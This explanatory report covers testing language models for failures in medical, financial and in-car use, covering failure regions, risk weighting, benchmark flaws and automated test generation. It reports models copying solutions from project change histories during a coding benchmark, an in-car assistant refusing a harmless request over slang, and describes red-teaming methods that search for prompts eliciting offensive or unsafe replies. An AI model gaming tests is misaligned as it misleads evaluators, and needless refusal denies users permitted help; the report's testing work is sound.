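# Generating failing inputs to find where language models are most dangerous in high-stakes use

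## Failing inputs, failure regions and risk

Failure-finding tests search for inputs that a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, handles badly. They complement the more familiar static benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule. The result of a benchmark is a single score, the share of questions the model got right. A model can score well and still fail on a small class of requests. When hospitals, banks and other organisations build models into software that answers patients' questions or reads financial documents, errors on that small class may do the most harm.

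Testers who look for that class first generate new inputs that might make the model fail. They then check that each failure is real, group the failures into kinds, and rank the kinds by how often they occur in use and how much harm they do. Much of the vocabulary comes from ordinary software testing, where researchers began studying the shape of program failures around 1980. Some of the assumptions behind it do not hold for language models.

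### What counts as a failure

The target model is the language model under test, or the application built on it. A test input is a question that testers send to the target model, often with extra material such as a patient record. The oracle is what testers use to judge whether the answer is acceptable. It may be a known correct answer, a rule, an expert or another language model. A failing input is one for which the target model's answer breaks a stated requirement.

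In *PROBELLM*, an automated search for model failures, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define an indicator F(x), which is 1 if the oracle rejects the answer to input x and 0 if it accepts it. The average of F over a set of inputs is the set's failure rate. The oracle can also start from a numerical score. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested in-car assistants by scoring each answer and converting the score to 0 or 1. If a driver asks for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4, the assistant fails if it offers one that is Chinese, has a lower rating or does not exist.

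The classical theory treats F(x) as a fixed property of the input. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, explicitly assume that a repeated input always gives the same result. This assumption fails for language models because they build an answer piece by piece and usually draw each piece at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model should always take the most likely piece, but results can still vary between runs. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of models that build websites, reports that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero. The effect is smaller for single questions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, found that repeated runs without random sampling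 differed in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases, which they attribute to the software and hardware that run the model.

For a language model, the useful quantity is p(x), the probability that a fresh run on input x fails. Testers estimate it by running the same input several times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) ran 544 elementary prompts six times on each of 18 models. Its strictest score requires 16 correct answers in a row, four on each of four closely related prompts. About half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and about half from prompts that it failed on only some runs.

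Some testers turn the probability back into a pass-or-fail label. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) counts an input as passing if at least half of its runs are correct. This rule is convenient for sorting tests but poorly suited to a hospital, where a dosing question would pass even if one in six nurses who asked it got a wrong dose.

### Why testers look for regions

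A single failing input is of limited use, since users will rarely send exactly those words again. Testers want the set of related inputs around it that also fail. The reason to expect such a set comes from numerical programs, where each input is a point in a space of numbers. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) collects the evidence. White and Cohen showed in 1980 that a wrong condition at a branching point in a program often sends a connected region of inputs down the wrong path. In 1993, Bishop examined faults in control functions for nuclear reactors and found that virtually every fault caused failures in one connected region.

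In 1996 Chan and colleagues sorted the shapes of failure regions into block, strip and point patterns. Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, give a few lines of faulty code for each. Suppose a program takes two numbers, X and Y. If it returns X instead of 2X whenever both numbers lie between 0 and 10, every input in that square fails, which makes a block. If the programmer wrote "Y is at most 0" instead of "Y is at most 1", the program takes the wrong branch for a thin band of Y values at every value of X, which makes a strip. If the program subtracts instead of adding only when X and Y are both multiples of 4, the failures are isolated points scattered over the whole input space. Chan and colleagues argued that blocks and strips are much more common than points.

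The patterns have rough counterparts in a medical assistant. A block might be all questions about one drug for newborns. A strip might be every question that gives a weight in pounds, whatever the drug. Isolated points would be odd wordings that make the model fail for no visible reason.

The boundaries between failure regions are less clear for a language model than for a program. Frankl and colleagues define a failure region as a set of failing inputs that some change to the program repairs exactly. A language model has no line of code that a programmer could correct, and retraining it changes many answers at once. This report therefore uses a looser working definition: a failure region is a describable set of related inputs on which the target model fails much more often than elsewhere, though not necessarily on every input. Testers can look for the region's edge by varying one failing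 input until failures become less frequent.

### Spreading tests apart

If failing inputs cluster together, passing inputs do too, and an input close to one that has passed will probably also pass. Adaptive random testing, which dates from 2001, therefore chooses new tests far from earlier ones. The tester starts with one random input. For each later test, they draw several random candidates, measure how far each is from the nearest input already run, run the candidate with the largest distance, and discard the rest. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 100 and the tester has already run 10 and 50. If the candidates are 15, 48 and 85, their distances from the nearest earlier test are 5, 2 and 35, so the tester runs 85.

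On 12 numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors, the method in most cases needed 30–50% fewer tests than plain random testing to reach the first failure. In the 2009 paper, Chen and colleagues report a proof that no strategy can cut the expected number of tests by more than half if the tester knows the size and shape of the failure region but not its location, so the method cannot do much better. For example, if the region fills a hundredth of the space, random testing takes 100 tests on average to hit it. A perfect grid of 100 tests must hit it once, on average about halfway through.

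Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?*, argue that the time spent calculating distances cancels out the method's gain. On a small program that classifies triangles, random testing finds failures in a few milliseconds, while the adaptive method takes prohibitively long. They conclude that the adaptive method is of little use in most situations. Their objection is weaker for language models because each test requires a slow, paid query and often a person to judge the answer. Yoon and colleagues needed 67 seconds to choose 500 test inputs out of 1,000 with one distance measure, which is little compared with the time needed to run and judge them.

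Adaptive random testing may not suit free text, which varies along a great many dimensions. According to *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020), the method works best when failures are rare, failure regions are few and compact, and inputs vary along few dimensions.

### What "near" means for text

The distance between two numbers is the difference between them. Chen and colleagues write in the 2009 paper that, for other inputs, distance should estimate how likely two inputs are to fail in the same way. Ordinary distance does this for numerical programs because they usually process nearby numbers in similar ways. Nobody has an equally good measure for sentences.

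A common substitute is the embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Embeddings are weak on the details that matter in a prescription. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) reports that 13 embedding models averaged 0.54 accuracy on a test of numerical details where guessing scores 0.5. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), similarity followed how numbers are written more closely than their size for 19 of 24 models. Embeddings also handle negation poorly because their similarity mainly reflects topic, as *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "the patient is not allergic to penicillin" may therefore have similar embeddings, though they call for opposite answers.

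The choice of distance changes what a search finds. Yoon and colleagues tried several distances on 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with blanks for the user's material, and scored each ordering of the tests from 0 to 100 by how early the failures came up. A distance based on how well two texts compress together beat random order by 7.24% on average, while one based on sentence embeddings gave no statistically significant gain. Results varied widely by task. On a task about following directions, compression scored 82.6 against 48.3 for random order, but on a task of sorting descriptions into categories, it scored 51.9 against 66.6 for embeddings. On some tasks, a given distance did worse than random order.

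Testers can also describe each input by a list of features. Sorokin and colleagues use discrete features such as type of venue, minimum rating, politeness and misspellings, and have a language model turn each combination into a sentence. A tester of a dosing assistant might choose age band, drug, kidney function and unit of weight, then measure the distance between two questions by counting the features on which they differ. The search can vary only the listed features, so a feature nobody thought of is tested only by accident. In the in-car and safety tests, Sorokin and colleagues found that rewarding distance from earlier failures, which they measured with text embeddings, produced fewer failures but more types of them, a sensible trade for a tester who wants to know the different ways a model fails.

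Language-model failures may not cluster as tightly as those of numerical programs. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, the four prompts in each family differ only in small edits such as renamed objects or reordered clauses. Among the 12 best models, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others, and 61–85% of the families with any failure had exactly one troublesome prompt. The failures therefore look more scattered than clustered. Different models still tend to fail the same prompt, so the failures are not just random noise. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Faghih and colleagues also found that rewording a question changes correctness more than asking it again. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, two answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B disagreed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording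 stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed.

These are mostly general-knowledge and puzzle questions, and strong models nearly always solve the exam's prompts. Failures may fill a region more consistently where a model lacks some piece of medical or financial knowledge, but a tester cannot assume this. A failing input is a reason to suspect a region, but showing that the failure rate there is high takes many more inputs.

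### From failure rate to risk

A region with a high failure rate matters little if nobody ever asks about it. Frankl and colleagues account for this with the operational profile, the frequencies with which different inputs occur in actual use. If Q(x) is the share of requests that are x, the probability that a random request fails is the sum, over all inputs, of Q(x) × F(x). For a language model, p(x) takes the place of F(x). Testers can't list every possible question, so they multiply each region's share of use by its failure rate and add up the results. The total is the deployment failure rate, the share of real requests on which the system fails.

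Frankl and colleagues deliberately leave the consequences of failure out of their model, while noting that these can vary greatly from one bug to another. In medicine and finance they have to come back in. Severity is the harm done by a failure if nobody catches it, and with it the formula becomes:

risk of a region = share of use × failure rate × severity

The sum over all regions is the expected harm per request. A critical risk region is one that contributes a large share of that sum.

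The three factors can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. A hospital tests an assistant that answers questions about drug doses and divides the questions into three regions. One unit of severity is the harm from a typical error on a routine question about an adult patient.

| Region | Share of benchmark | Share of use | Failure rate | Severity | Failures per 10,000 requests | Share of expected harm |
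|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine adult questions | 90% | 80% | 2% | 1 | 160 | 1% |
| Children's doses by weight | 8% | 15% | 10% | 10 | 150 | 13% |
| Children with kidney disease | 2% | 5% | 40% | 50 | 200 | 86% |

On the benchmark, the assistant fails 1.8% + 0.8% + 0.8% = 3.4% of the time, so its score is 96.6%. In deployment, where questions about children are more common, it fails on 1.6% + 1.5% + 2.0% = 5.1% of requests. The expected harm per request is 0.016 + 0.15 + 1.0 = 1.166 units, and failures on questions about children with kidney disease account for 1.0 of it, or about 86%. If the developers removed every error on routine adult questions, the deployment failure rate would fall from 5.1% to 3.5% and the expected harm by about 1%. Halving the failure rate on questions about children with kidney disease would lower the deployment failure rate only to 4.1% but cut the expected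 harm by 43%.

A search's discovery rate, the share of its inputs that turn out to be failing inputs, is easy to confuse with the failure rate in actual use. The discovery rate depends on where the tester chooses to look. In the same example, a tester who sent the assistant only questions about children with kidney disease would see it fail 40% of the time, but the hospital's staff would still see it fail on 5.1% of their requests.

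Severity is the most subjective number in the table, because someone has to judge how much worse one error is than another. If the harm of an error for a child with kidney disease were 10 units instead of 50, that region would account for about 55% of the expected harm and still rank first, but by a much smaller margin. The shares of use are also estimates, which a hospital would have to make from records of real requests.

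## Why a high benchmark score can hide dangerous failures

The invented hospital assistant scored 96.6% on its benchmark, yet 86% of the expected harm came from a region with only 2% of the questions. Real benchmarks can hide failures in the same way and in several others. They may contain too few questions about rare cases, count every error the same, or run each question only once. The questions may have appeared in the model's training data, or the scoring may accept wrong answers. A hospital may also deploy a different system from the one tested, and its staff and patients may use it in ways the benchmark doesn't cover.

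### Few questions, equal weights, one run

MedQA is a widely used medical benchmark that takes its questions from licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 236 MedQA questions relevant to ten common medical scenarios. Forty were about pneumonia, but only ten were about subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. A model that gets one in ten questions about the bleed wrong has a 35% chance of answering all ten correctly. Even getting all ten wrong would lower its score on a 1,000-question benchmark by only one percentage point.

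Most benchmarks also count errors without weighting them by severity. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) point out that a coding assistant does far more damage by deleting a company's database than by misspelling a command, but a pass-or-fail score counts both as failures. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested what a score weighted by harm would add in medicine. They took 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and physicians made 1,000 variants of them. Specialists then rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do.

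Language models score near the top of medical knowledge benchmarks, but on one set of patient cases, between 2.9% and 24.6% of their answers could have led to severe harm, depending on the model. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test that the patient needed. Multiple-choice exams are poorly suited to finding omissions because they list the right action among the options. The percentages describe potential harm, assuming that someone follows the model's advice exactly.

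The third problem is running each question only once. Answers vary between runs, as the previous section described, and a pass-or-fail score does not show how bad the worst run can be. Perrett and colleagues gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an older OpenAI model, the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition, which asked for one script to estimate the effect of a treatment in each of 7,700 datasets. The model wrote 20 scripts from these instructions. Eight performed about as well as the middling entries in the original competition, three did not run, and five were catastrophically wrong. The two worst had a typical error of more than 100 billion standard deviations, while statisticians call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.

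A tester who ran the task once would have had a 40% chance of seeing a competent script and a 25% chance of seeing a disastrous one. Perrett and colleagues contrast this spread with the small differences between the human experts' entries. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the human teams chose what to submit while the researchers counted every script the model wrote. But the spread in the model's scripts is still a serious problem for anyone who plans to use just one.

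### Questions the model has already seen

Much of the evidence on leaked questions comes from software, particularly a benchmark called SWE-bench. Each task gives a model a real project's code and a description of a problem that the project's programmers have since fixed. The model writes a change to the code, known as a patch, which the benchmark checks with tests the model has not seen. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks that engineers screened for faults. Because the projects are public, their fixes can end up in a model's training data.

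OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for such leaks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task, to draw out details they could not have worked out from the question. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. OpenAI had also noticed that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the setting was added in about version 4.1 of the software.

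A model can also find answers during the test. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the software projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Testers can check for leaks by keeping some questions private. Wu and colleagues did this with their medical cases, then exposed two models to the public cases to see what memorisation would look like. Both models became nearly perfect on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models in the main study showed that pattern, so leaks probably do not explain their scores.

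### Scoring that gets answers wrong

Scoring errors are easiest to study in software, because researchers can run a program on new inputs and see what happens. HumanEval, a common test of coding ability in 2023, is a set of 164 short tasks. The model writes a function for each task, and the benchmark compares the function's results with the correct results on an average of 9.6 inputs. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, suspected that this was too few and built a tool, EvalPlus, to add more.

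EvalPlus first asks ChatGPT for about 30 tricky inputs for a task. It then makes many small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and discards any input that the task does not allow. It runs the model's function and a reference solution on every remaining input and compares the outputs. This raised the average to 764.1 tests per task. With the added tests, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. One error that the original tests had missed was in a function that should return the items two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted the items but, in the last step, converted the result to a data type that does not keep its order.

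Liu and colleagues also found 18 defects in the reference solutions, equal to 11% of the tasks. One solution rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date because of a missing bracket.

Later audits found the same weakness in SWE-bench Verified. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) noticed that the benchmark ran only the test files that programmers had changed along with the original fix. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They also looked for patches that passed but behaved differently from the original fix, inspected 77 of them by hand, and judged 28.6% of those certainly wrong. They estimated that weak tests raised the scores of the three tools they studied by about 6 percentage points.

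In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests by having a language model write patches that looked right but contained a subtle mistake, and then write new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected about one in five (2,184 of 11,041) of the patches that had counted toward the scores of 30 leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Tests can also be too strict. In one SWE-bench task, the model must stop a date form from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. A fix passes the hidden test only if it returns the exact text "0-0-0", which isn't in the task description. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

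OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in Pro were also broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete fixes through. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since repaired some of the faulty tasks and discarded others, leaving 642.

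Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for over-strict tests automatically. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and a task counted as over-strict only if both flagged it. On tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% in Pro. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests on the flagged Verified tasks and ran 2,186 patches that had previously failed. Of these, 61% now passed, which would raise the leading systems' scores by up to 12 percentage points. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because when the model was made to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed too.

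The same benchmark therefore overstates ability on some tasks and understates it on others. Wrong passes are the more dangerous error because they hide failures. Wrong fails can mislead people who study unsolved tasks to learn where models are weak. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 leading systems had solved, but only 5% of those that nearly all had solved, so these people would mostly be studying faults in the benchmark. Medical benchmarks may have similar faults, which are harder to find because nobody can check a treatment plan by running it.

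### The product and the model

Benchmarks usually send questions directly to a model, but hospitals and banks deploy applications that add their own instructions, documents and settings, any of which can change the answers. These additions may improve them. Wu and colleagues found that four clinical products that look up medical sources before answering made fewer severe errors than general-purpose models. But adding a prompt that encouraged complete recommendations improved the general-purpose models and made the clinical products worse.

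Testing a model through an API may also give different results from testing the product itself. Wu and colleagues typed about a tenth of their cases into several clinical products by hand. In every comparison they could make, the product did worse by hand than in the automated test. They did most of the manual testing about a month earlier, so product updates may explain part of the difference. A bank validating a customer chatbot would still do better to test the finished application than to rely on the underlying model's score.

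### People using the model

Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial to see what happens when members of the public use a language model for medical advice. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten short scenarios, written as if the participant had the symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. Three groups each used a different model, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

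| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

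The first three rows show where information was lost. Some was lost because participants didn't tell the models enough. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out details the model needed, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The rest was lost when a model named a relevant condition but the participant left it out of the final answer. The models usually suggested more than one condition, only about a third of the suggestions were correct, and participants did little better than that when choosing among them.

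The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with a model and had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar messages, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Benchmark questions and simulated users, the usual substitutes for human testing, would not have predicted these results. Models' scores on the matching MedQA questions were largely unrelated to participants' scores, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores did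 not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

The trial took place in 2024, and today's models are much stronger. They may ask better questions and explain more clearly, which would narrow the gap. The participants were also reading about symptoms, not feeling them. More recently, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 doctors worked through specialist cases with and without GPT-5.4. Unlike the public in the earlier trial, the doctors did better with the model's help. But they often left out its useful recommendations, and still scored below leading models working alone. A benchmark score for the model would have overstated how well these doctors did with its help.

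### Rating the benchmarks themselves

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a rating system called BenchRisk from many of these problems. They read the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 failure modes (ways a benchmark can mislead someone deciding whether to use a model) and 196 mitigations (precautions a benchmark's makers can take).

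Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1, which measures how much it would damage the benchmark's usefulness, and a likelihood that starts at 1. The risk is the severity multiplied by the likelihood. A mitigation lowers the severity or the likelihood by a set proportion, and the benchmark earns points equal to the reduction in risk. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may tune their model to it. McGregor and colleagues give this problem a severity of 0.8. If the benchmark's makers restrict access, the likelihood falls by 70%, from 1 to 0.3. The risk drops from 0.8 to 0.24, and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

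The researchers add up the points in each of five categories and convert each total to a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 100 would mean that the benchmark's makers had dealt with every known risk in that category. One category, longevity, reflects how well a benchmark will hold up as developers get used to it. The scores for four benchmarks are uneven.

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
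|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (safety) | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 6 | 71 | 47 | 82 | 40 | 49 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0 | 42 | 31 | 79 | 37 | 38 |

Of the 26 benchmarks, 24 scored 28 or less for longevity, mainly because academic researchers publish their questions so that others can repeat the work, which also makes the questions easy to leak. No benchmark scored above 59 for comprehensiveness, and 16 had no precaution against defining a task more broadly than their questions could cover. A general benchmark can miss rare failures because it can include a subject without testing the dangerous cases within it.

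BenchRisk scores depend heavily on judgement. When five of the researchers separately rated the same benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 mitigations. Some of the researchers also worked on AILuminate, the benchmark with the highest score. BenchRisk is most useful as a checklist for someone about to rely on a benchmark, because it counts the precautions the benchmark's makers took, not the bad decisions people made after reading the results.

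### What benchmarks can still do

Benchmarks are still useful. If a model fails on 20% of ordinary requests, a few hundred well-chosen questions will reveal it. Benchmarks also let developers compare models on the same tasks. McGregor and colleagues accept that a benchmark can be valuable for research even if it is a poor basis for deciding what to deploy. Rankings can also carry over to new questions of the same kind. In the medical study by Wu and colleagues, models' scores on the public and private cases had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match.

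Rankings are less reliable when models have similar scores. With the additional EvalPlus tests, two open models overtook ChatGPT, but GPT-4 stayed well ahead of them all. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, all 30 leading systems changed rank and the first fell to fifth. But the original top five had been within 2.4 percentage points of one another, and the average system lost 14.56 points, so small differences in their losses were enough to reorder them. A large lead on a sound benchmark is still good evidence that one model is better at that kind of task.

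Even a reliable ranking by benchmark score can be the wrong ranking for a hospital. Suppose we compare the assistant in the earlier example with a second one. The second fails on 5% of routine adult questions, compared with 2% for the first, but on only 5% of questions about children with kidney disease, compared with 40%. Both fail on 10% of questions about children's doses. The second assistant's benchmark score is 94.6%, two points lower than the first's, and it fails slightly more often in use, on 5.75% of requests instead of 5.1%. However, its expected harm per request is 0.315 units, compared with 1.166 for the first.

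## How new failing inputs are generated

A hospital can compare two assistants in this way only if it has tested both on enough questions about children with kidney disease. A benchmark may contain hardly any, so testers have to supply their own. Writing them by hand is slow, and people mostly test for failures they already have in mind, so researchers have built programs that write many test questions. The programs differ mainly in how they use earlier test results to choose the next questions.

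### Random questions and small changes

The simplest method is random generation, which ignores earlier results. The tester lists the ways in which questions can differ, such as the drug, the patient's age and the unit of weight, picks a value for each at random, and writes a question to match. Random generation needs no knowledge of the target model, so researchers use it as the baseline for cleverer methods. But when failures are rare, someone has to judge many correct answers to find one failure.

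A tester who already has a failing input can change it slightly and try again, much as EvalPlus did with tricky inputs for programming tasks. With a medical question, the tester might change the patient's age, swap the drug for a related one or add a spelling mistake. Small changes help find where a region of failures ends but are less likely to lead to a different kind of failure.

### Tests written by a language model

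Language models made it possible to generate whole questions without templates. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), mostly at DeepMind, ran an early large experiment to find what would make a chatbot give offensive replies, described in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text flagged the failures.

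They first gave the question-writing model the opening of a numbered list, headed "List of questions to ask someone", and let it continue. It produced half a million different questions. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of them, which gave 18,444 failing inputs.

Perez and colleagues then tried three ways of learning from these results. The method that took the least computation was to put five of the earlier questions into the list as examples before asking for another. They chose the examples at random but heavily favoured questions that had drawn offensive replies. A question whose reply the smaller model rated 90% likely to be offensive was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply it rated 10% likely. This raised the share of offensive replies and kept the questions about as varied as before. Training the question-writing model on the failing inputs raised the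 share similarly but made the questions less varied.

The third method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. Here, more offensive replies from the chatbot earned the question-writing model a higher reward. The share of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" A penalty for straying from the model's original way of writing reduced this repetition. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and as effective as those that paid human testers had written for an earlier study.

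The chatbot was the same throughout, so the rise from 3.7% to more than 40% came only from a better search. Perez and colleagues warn that a model that writes test questions covers some topics and groups of people more than others. A failure that appears only a few times in testing may therefore be more common in use, so they advise testers to examine small groups of failures as well as large ones.

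### Searching through combinations of features

Reinforcement learning gives the tester little control over which kinds of question the search tries. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that works on a list of features instead. This search is the forerunner of the diversity-guided search of in-car assistants described earlier, and most of its developers work at the carmaker BMW.

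The features fall into three groups. Content features describe what the user wants, such as a type of venue, a cuisine or a minimum rating. Style features describe how the user asks, for example politely, in slang or indirectly. Perturbation features add the noise of real speech, such as missing words, fillers like "hm", and words replaced by others that sound the same. In Sorokin and colleagues' safety tests, which checked whether a model would help with harmful requests, eight features gave 5,600 combinations. In their navigation tests, where a driver asks an assistant to find a place, 13 features gave 11,664,000 combinations, which would take about 675 days to test at five seconds each.

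The search instead runs about 1,000 tests and uses the results to choose which combinations to try. It represents each test as a row of numbers. A feature with a natural order becomes a fraction: its position, counting from 0, divided by the number of possible values. If the possible ratings are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, a rating of 4 becomes 1/4, or 0.25. A feature without a natural order becomes its position in a list, so "hospital" might be 0, "bar" 1 and "restaurant" 2. The search changes the two types differently because the order of the second list has no meaning. Fixed rules remove combinations that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop.

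A language model then turns each combination into a request. For the navigation tests, its prompt contains the features, a 12-word limit and ten example requests, five written by hand and five from an existing collection of dialogues. For example, the combination of a polite tone, an Italian bar and a rating of 4 becomes "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". Two experts checked 50 of the generated requests and judged 93.5% valid on average.

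The assistant answers the request, and the search scores the answer on a scale to show which passing tests came close to failing. In the safety tests, a language model rates each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). In the navigation tests, each answer gets two scores. The first combines ratings of the reply's relevance (55%), its directness (30%) and whether it offers a next step (15%). The second compares the suggested venue with the request and counts the type of venue twice as much as any other detail. The test counts as a failure if either score is below 0.75.

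The search finds new tests by roughly imitating evolution. It starts with 20 random tests and then repeats four steps for two hours for the safety tests and three hours for the navigation tests.

1. **Selection.** It draws a few tests at random and picks the one with the worst answer as a parent. It does this repeatedly to get enough parents.
2. **Crossover.** It swaps features between two parents. From an Italian restaurant with a rating of 4 and a German bar with a rating of 5, it might make a German restaurant with a rating of 4 and an Italian bar with a rating of 5.
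3. **Mutation.** It changes some features at random. In the navigation tests, each of the 13 features has a 7% chance of changing, so on average about one feature changes per test.
4. **Survival.** It runs the new tests and keeps the 20 most promising. With two scores, one test beats another if its answer is at least as bad on both scores and worse on one. Where neither test beats the other, the search prefers the one whose scores are less like those of the rest.

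The search also removes near-duplicates, which it recognises by comparing the embeddings of the requests.

This can work better than chance. Suppose, for example, that the assistant fails only when a driver uses slang and also asks for parking. If either feature alone lowers the assistant's score from 1.0 to 0.9, tests with one of them will tend to survive, and crossover will soon combine them. If neither feature affects the score on its own, the search will find the combination only by luck.

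Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with three other methods given the same amount of time. Random search draws combinations of features at random. T-wise testing covers every combination of values for any four features at least once. ASTRAL, an earlier tool for safety tests only, works through the combinations of a smaller set of features. STELLAR found 2.5 times as many failures as these methods on average, and up to 4.3 times as many. The share of its tests that failed ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for the small model Mistral 7B in the safety tests, and from 24% to 39% in the navigation tests.

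A BMW expert with seven years' experience reviewed nine types of failure in the company's navigation assistant and considered all of them realistic. Earlier testing had missed two of them. In one, a slip in the wording led the assistant to search for a venue by the wrong name. In the other, the assistant gave the driver technical instructions meant for the software, such as which filter to apply.

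A later paper by Sorokin and colleagues added tests of an assistant that controls a car's windows, lights and heating. The features in these tests have about 1.87 billion combinations. One request asked the assistant to turn off a reading light, shut down the climate control and "kill the fan". The assistant refused the whole request, probably because it mistook the slang for a threat. On BMW's own version of this assistant, the guided searches did significantly better than random testing with only one of the three language models tested.

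Nobody has yet shown that STELLAR works as well in medicine or finance, since these experiments covered only safety questions and in-car assistants. A hospital could fairly easily list suitable features for a dosing assistant, but scoring its replies would be harder. A navigation assistant returns a structured record of the venue, which a program can compare with the request, but a reply about a child's treatment may be partly right in ways that only a clinician can grade.

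### Predicting failures before running a test

In STELLAR, a test provides information only once it has been run. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reduces the number of tests by first predicting which questions the target model will get wrong. It gives each question a failure score of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and uses a Gaussian process to estimate the scores of untested questions.

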